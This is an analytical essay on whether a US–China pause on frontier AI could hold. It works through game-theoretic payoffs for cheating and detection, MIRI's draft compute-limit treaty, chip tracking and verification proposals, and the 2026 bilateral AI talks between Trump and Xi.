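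In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan works out when a pause of this kind would be self-enforcing. The payoffs used earlier (C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6) come from that paper. Each government values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and the two share control equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each government, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. A country that advances alone takes all the control, which gives it 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

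Suppose that when a country cheats, inspectors discover it at random times, at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of at least one finding within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To deter cheating, this has to reach the 32 per cent threshold derived earlier, which means

m ≥ ln((T − R)/(C − R))/w = 0.383/w.

With a 12-month window, a rate of 0.032 findings a month is enough. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find anything.

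Each government will also join only if its monitoring cost is no more than C − R = 1.5, its gain from having a deal instead of a race. Gan sets that cost at 27m for each country, where m is the number of findings a month, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only while the window is at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or about 6.9 months.

In Gan's example, the window starts at 12 months and shrinks as the pause continues. The laggard is only six months behind, but it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. This is because about four-fifths of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to copy as it catches up. During the pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute. A laggard that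 starts cheating a year into the pause therefore has four times the compute and twice the research speed it had at the start, so it closes the same gap sooner.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring (racing = 1.0) | Can the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 | Yes |
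| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

Cooperation can last until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, it can last until month 31.8, when too little of Gan's 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the deal cannot start. A leader that needs two months to restart its programme can rely on the deal only until month 10.9.

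A laggard that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything. No deal could then begin unless monitoring became much cheaper, though halving its cost would be enough. Gan suggests prolonging a deal by requiring both countries to do the same safety research, which makes cooperation safer, raises C to 2.6 and extends the deal to month 25.5. In these equations, the window shrinks only because compute grows, so a treaty that also froze the number of chips would stop it from shrinking.

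### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan does not offer month 18.9 as a forecast and notes that there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and control. The example also differs from Plan A. It lasts three years instead of five, and it begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, well before AI matches top human experts.

Whether a deal can hold depends heavily on the level of danger, and more danger does not always help. In a version based on the AI Futures Project's own risk estimates, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. As in the game of chicken, the leader would rather stay paused than answer a breakout, so its threat to resume racing is not credible. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and the deal can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start,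 but cooperation is worth so little that the deal lasts about three days.

It is also unclear how much a successful breakout would gain. In Gan's simulation, a laggard that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the top of the capability scale first, in month 39.6, even if it waits out the full 36 months. The temptation payoff of 3.2 therefore makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a government could use it before the other side caught up.

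The model assumes that inspectors never accuse an honest country. The results change if false alarms wreck one honest pause in ten but don't affect a cheating country's prospects. Cooperation is then worth 2.35, the shortest workable window rises from 6.9 to 9.8 months, and the deal runs out at about month 8.

Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the military value of what inspectors learn, which Coe and Vaynman say is why arms control is rare. At the start of the pause, each side gains 1.5 and monitoring uses up 0.86 of that, leaving a margin of 0.64. A country would refuse to sign if openness damaged its security by more than this margin. By month 18, the margin is only 0.04.

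When monitoring is just sufficient to deter a breakout, an attempt would still have a 68 per cent chance of success. A government that tried one because it misjudged the odds, or cared more about winning than Gan assumes, would therefore probably succeed. Even if both countries spent their entire gain on monitoring, a breakout at the start would succeed 51 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. These figures are better evidence that two governments might agree to a pause than that either would be safe during one.

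### Sharing discoveries with the laggard

A deal that freezes the current order offers less to the country in second place. If the leader expected to get 60 per cent of the control from a race, instead of half, the deal in Gan's model would end in month 2.9 because the second-place country would gain too little from it.

The leader could try to pay the laggard to hold back. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), explains why cash is unlikely to work without a court to enforce the deal. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once it is too far ahead for the laggard to threaten it. The laggard foresees this and turns the deal down. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

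Stafford and Trager propose that the leader share some of its discoveries while the laggard gives up one kind of research. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its side of the bargain. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow. A laggard far behind cannot compel the leader to make a deal, and one that is nearly level presumably has too good a chance of winning to accept one. Within those limits, the bargain can work even when the two sides cannot observe each other perfectly.

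Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a historical parallel. Under the treaty, countries that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. They acknowledge that alliances with nuclear powers also discouraged proliferation, and that critics think civilian help spread weapons technology.

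In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the leader's ideas spread to the laggard lengthens the catch-up time by 2.9 months. Deliberately sharing AI discoveries would presumably shorten it, so a leader that shared them to win the laggard's consent would have less time to respond.

### Threatening the laggard's trade

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an article in the magazine Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib (2026) also start from the difficulty that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get an agreement that restrains both countries.

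Such a threat works by lowering R, the payoff from racing. Suppose it cut China's payoff from 1.0 to 0.7 and left the American payoff unchanged. China would gain more from a deal and lose more if inspectors caught it cheating, and under Gan's formulas the deal could then last until about month 23. A harsher threat could backfire. If it pushed China's payoff from racing below 0.6, China would do better to stay paused than to answer an American breakout, so the United States would risk little by cheating.

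Washington would also have to convince Beijing that it would impose the restrictions if talks failed and lift them if talks succeeded. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a tension in American technology controls between bargaining with China and strict enforcement, and considers a middle path more likely than either. Such a policy may be too vague to serve as a threat or a reward.

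Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argues instead for separating safety talks from the economic contest, and notes that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had warned that such talks could be another attempt at containment. Analysts quoted by Yang (2026), in *Will Donald Trump's China squeeze for summit leverage actually work?*, feared that new tariffs and technology curbs would sour the meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. Such pressure gives Beijing no reason to sign an agreement if it expects the pressure to continue regardless.

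### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system modelled on nuclear deterrence that does not require governments to sign an agreement or pay for joint inspections. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage that bid, by means ranging from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. The threat of sabotage lowers T, the payoff from cheating.

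A similar threat may already exist. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for seeming to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND analyst, objects that the threat is not credible because neither country could do enough damage without using nuclear weapons. A supporter could reply that sabotage need not be devastating or certain to work. With Gan's payoffs, a 32 per cent chance of returning a country to an even race is enough to deter it. The reply is much weaker if the winner keeps its advantage permanently, because the required chance was 83 per cent when permanent victory was worth 10 a period.

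Whether a government would carry out the threat is also uncertain. A government facing permanent subordination might well want to, which would make the threat a warning in Schelling's terms. But if sabotage risked nuclear war, the same government might prefer to come second, and a rival that knew this could go ahead.

Sabotage also requires each side to detect a dangerous project in time, without inspectors. Mistakes would do more harm than under a treaty, because a government that resumes racing after a false alarm can stop again, but it cannot undo an attack on a data centre. A treaty might reduce the risk of a mistaken attack by letting each side check its suspicions. But each side would also learn exactly where the other keeps its chips, which would make sabotage easier.

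## Whether AI agreements could be verified

Gan's model represents inspection as a single number, the rate at which inspectors detect cheating. Whether real inspectors could reach the required rate depends on what a treaty forbids and where it allows them to look. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty detailed enough to assess on both points.

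### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would hold off superintelligence, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, a third would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would therefore press every other country to join.

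Its central rule limits training compute:

| Size of a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Coalition must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |

The limit is low. For comparison, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. But companies could keep using existing models, so a cheater would start from the best of those. The limit lengthens the response window by the time the cheater would need to develop that model into a decisive one. It also gives inspectors something definite to look for, though it does not make cheating easier to detect.

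Detection depends mainly on tracking chips. Intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and inspections of suspect sites to look for existing AI chips. Owners would move the chips into monitored facilities, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because the chips are expensive and specialised, few companies make them, and frontier development needs thousands of them.

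Tracking also lengthens the response window, because a cheat has to make do with the chips it has managed to hide. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that. On those assumptions, a secret run would take roughly this long:

| Hidden chips | Run of 10²⁴ operations | Run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 79 years |
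| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months |

Inspectors who overlook a thousand chips could easily miss a run just above the ceiling, but a run a hundred times larger would take those chips years, giving inspectors time to find it. Newer chips shorten all these times. Tracking also would not slow a government that expelled the inspectors and used its declared chips. With 100,000 of them, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a month. Everyone would know about the breach, so the outcome would depend on how much the government's rival could do in that month.

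The draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. The ban would also lengthen the window, since better algorithms let a cheat do more with the same hidden chips. But it would be hard to police. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and other methods. It took a defector to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme, and a few researchers with a small cluster would be easier to hide than that programme was.

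Members would respond to violations with sanctions, visa bans and restrictions on chip exports, and would disrupt a superintelligence project if necessary. These measures lower T, the payoff from cheating, if someone is willing and able to impose them. The coalition could probably impose them on a small country. If China or the United States cheated, the other would be the only power of comparable size, and both would sit on the council that governs the treaty.

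The threat to resume racing, which deters cheating in most of the models, is weak here. If a race ends in extinction, as MIRI's leaders expect, the victim of a breach would do better to stay paused. But a government that believed this would not want to cheat either. Two such governments would be in an assurance game, so inspections alone could reassure them. The danger comes from a government that signs without sharing the belief. Scher and colleagues assume that the coalition would be deeply worried about superintelligence, and concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

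### What present tools can check

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues assessed a wider range of agreements. They deliberately made the task hard by assuming that developers could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms might improve quickly. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too.

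| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
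| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Most of the agreements that governments could verify now would restrain nobody. A training limit governs what data centres compute, so Harack and colleagues' assessment implies that it is not yet verifiable. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, think their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. The two groups probably differ partly because Scher and colleagues accept leaks of sensitive information as a consequence of the treaty, whereas Harack and colleagues look for methods that a security service could tolerate.

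One arrangement that Harack and colleagues describe needs two things that do not yet exist: a simple monitoring device for data centres, and a separate data centre that both governments have checked and that can run computations without revealing their contents. The devices could record cryptographic fingerprints of the work passing through the chips, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the data but do not reveal it. The operator would declare what each job was. Inspectors would choose pieces of work at random, and the shared data centre would repeat them and report only whether the results match.

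The sampling itself would take little computing. In a month, 100,000 H100s perform about 10²⁶ operations, so a forbidden run of 10²⁴ would occupy about 1 per cent of their time. If inspectors repeat 39 randomly chosen pieces of the month's work, they have a 32 per cent chance of hitting the hidden run, which is enough to deter it with the payoffs used earlier. Deterring a breakout that wins permanently requires an 83 per cent chance, which takes 177 pieces. The hard parts are building devices that the host government cannot fool and finding chips that were never connected to them.

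*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. Some of the technology has yet to be built or tested against determined attackers.

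If the six layers really were independent, each could be weak, since six layers that each detect cheating 7 per cent of the time would together detect it 35 per cent of the time. But a government that controls the building, the guards and the engineers' families may be able to defeat several layers at once. False alarms also add up. If each layer gives a false alarm about an honest country in 2 per cent of periods, at least one will do so in 11 per cent. Inspectors would have to treat a single alarm as a reason to investigate further, which would use up part of the response window.

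Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, are more cautious about what is ready. The Safe AI Forum published the paper in November, and its authors include Chinese and American scholars. It covers oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which roughly correspond to evidence from people, from computations that others can check, and from hardware. They treat the three as complementary and say that the methods vary in maturity. They want the two countries to develop the tools in a way both can trust, since neither is likely to rely on a device that only the other has designed. They also stress turning broad goals, such as developing AI safely, into specific claims that an inspector can check, such as that a company ran an agreed test before releasing a model.

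### Supervised development instead of a halt

A treaty could also let both sides keep building AI under supervision. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Onni Aarne and James Petrie propose attaching a small processor to each AI chip and sealing the two in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would check the chip's work against agreed rules. It could report whether the work complied without disclosing the work itself, or block whatever the rules forbid. Governments could update the rules as the technology changed.

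Aarne and Petrie argue that a deal of this kind may be more stable than a halt, because a country that keeps the deal still gets most of what it wants from AI and so gains less by cheating. In the notation used earlier, supervised development raises C. If C rose from 2.5 to 2.9 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 32 to 14 per cent. The honest side's researchers and data centres would also still be working, so it could respond to a breach without first restarting a programme.

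Continued development may also raise T, however, because a short burst of cheating gains more as both countries approach a decisive capability. If T rose to 4.5, inspectors would need a 46 per cent chance of catching a cheat, even with C at 2.9. Permitted work would also resemble forbidden work more closely than under a halt, and governments would have to deal with all the chips made before the new hardware existed.

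Scher and colleagues reject the idea for a different reason. They argue that no regulator could write rules that separate safe from dangerous development, because nobody knows how to make a very advanced AI reliably follow human values. If they are right, the hardware would enforce the wrong rules. If useful safety tests exist, supervised development requires less of each government than a halt and is probably easier to sustain.

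### Smaller runs, better algorithms

Limits on training compute weaken as researchers find ways to get more from each operation. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, then in about four years a training run of 10²⁴ operations will achieve what takes 10²⁶ today. If it falls by a factor of six each year, this will happen in about two and a half years.

Recent experience suggests that the problem is serious. Scher and colleagues point out that by late 2025, many models close to the frontier had taken only slightly more than 10²⁴ operations to train. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, took about 5 × 10²⁴. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, had set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶, twenty times what gpt-oss-120B used. MIRI's ceiling would prohibit a run of that model's size, but Scher and colleagues expect that by the time a treaty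 took effect, a run at the ceiling would produce a more capable model than it does today, perhaps much more capable.

Outsiders also have trouble estimating how much compute a model took. Scher and colleagues had confident estimates for only some well-known models, because public data are scarce. An overestimate could lead a rival to accuse an honest developer of breaking a limit. This difficulty supports Harack and colleagues' view that governments cannot learn much about each other's computations without the other side's cooperation.

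The coalition could respond by lowering the ceiling, but then many more sites would be capable of violating it. If the ceiling were 10²³ operations, a hundred H100s could complete a forbidden run in a month. The ban on algorithmic research would slow the erosion if it worked, but inspectors would find it the hardest part of the treaty to check.

Daley also points out that reasoning models can gain abilities by doing more computation when they answer a question, which leaves inspectors no new training run to find. He regards training compute as a usable warning sign for now, but expects that any treaty will have to change what it measures. Counting chips may stay useful for longer than measuring training runs, because the number of chips limits experiments and the running of models as well as training.

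### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley's main objection is that monitoring would reveal information about a country's AI work even if every device worked. He imagines a modest deal under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them, while both continue to develop AI. A series of totals that look harmless could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine the figures with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity data. It could also store everything until it had better AI to analyse it.

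Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between openness and security then becomes self-reinforcing. A government that fears what a rival might infer restricts access, which leaves doubts about whether it is complying. Opponents of the deal in the rival country use those doubts to demand stricter checks, which make the government more afraid of spying. Better analysis can therefore make agreement harder, because each piece of data reveals more secrets as well as more about compliance.

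The debate over a complete nuclear test ban shows how doubts about verification can grow. A country can muffle an underground test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity, but nobody knew how well this would work in practice. Opponents of the ban assumed conditions that favoured a cheater, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out. Daley expects similar arguments about what size of hidden training run a treaty must be able to detect.

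Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected country should be able to audit what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The shared data centre described above, which reports only a match or a mismatch, would be one way to do this. Daley also wants experts to test claims about evasion under assumptions that both sides accept beforehand, with independent replication, so that critics cannot cite every imaginable trick as proof that a treaty is unverifiable. He wants joint technical trials to begin before negotiators commit to positions. Scientists from several countries did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades.

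Daley says these measures would slow the cycle without ending it. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but whether filtering would work against a hostile state is still conjecture. Filtering also can't prevent spies from learning things by other means. Daley's argument does not show that monitoring always backfires, since a system that revealed little beyond whether a state was complying could widen the range of agreements both sides would accept.

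Speed also matters because a cheat may have copied the model by the time inspectors find a finished training run. Daley says such a finding provides information but no warning, so he wants checks during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that rise in steps, such as tighter inspections or the loss of access to markets.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

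Governments have so far agreed on much less. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the current talks to the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi in Beijing, and warns that disputes over access and verification could disrupt the talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held a first session in September as part of trade negotiations.

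Later that month, at their Washington summit, the two leaders formally set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. Neither step limits what anyone may build or provides for inspections or penalties. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

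The same article reported that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, expected the two sides to use the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he afterwards announced a different result, an agreement that AI should not launch major military operations without a human being involved. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower pledge in 2024, covering the decision to use nuclear weapons.

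The Chinese account is vaguer. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"; 杨 and 王, 2026), a report by the state news agency, says that Xi called for closer communication to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. It mentions a future action plan for "strategic stability", but no pledge on military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the pledge would work. Neither government appears to have published results from the dialogue's November session. In the week of the summit, the US commerce department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

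Schelling's small preparatory bargains give each side practice in keeping its word, but only if each can see whether the other has kept it. The military pledge doesn't meet this condition, because an outsider watching an attack could not tell whether a person had approved it. Harack and colleagues consider rules for AI-enabled weapons the hardest to verify. Both governments may keep the pledge anyway, because few leaders would want a machine to start a war for them, but then keeping it shows little about how either would behave under an agreement that required sacrifices.

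The incident channel comes closer, because if a serious accident became public and the country responsible had not reported it through the channel, the other would know it had failed to report. A government that had used the channel honestly several times would have earned some trust, and the channel could help resolve false alarms before they ended a larger deal. It would work better as practice if the two governments agreed in advance what counts as an incident and how soon to report it.

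A natural next step would be the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described, or talks on what developers must do before they release a system. Gilad Abiri proposes such talks between the two governments in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US–China AI dialogue should discuss next"), an opinion piece in Caixin. A duty to run agreed tests is specific enough to check and far less demanding than a halt. But in Schelling's Red Cross example, each gift was worth making because ninety-nine more could follow, and Washington and Beijing have announced no such sequence. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the unfinished business that AsiaOne lists for that meeting concerns tariffs.
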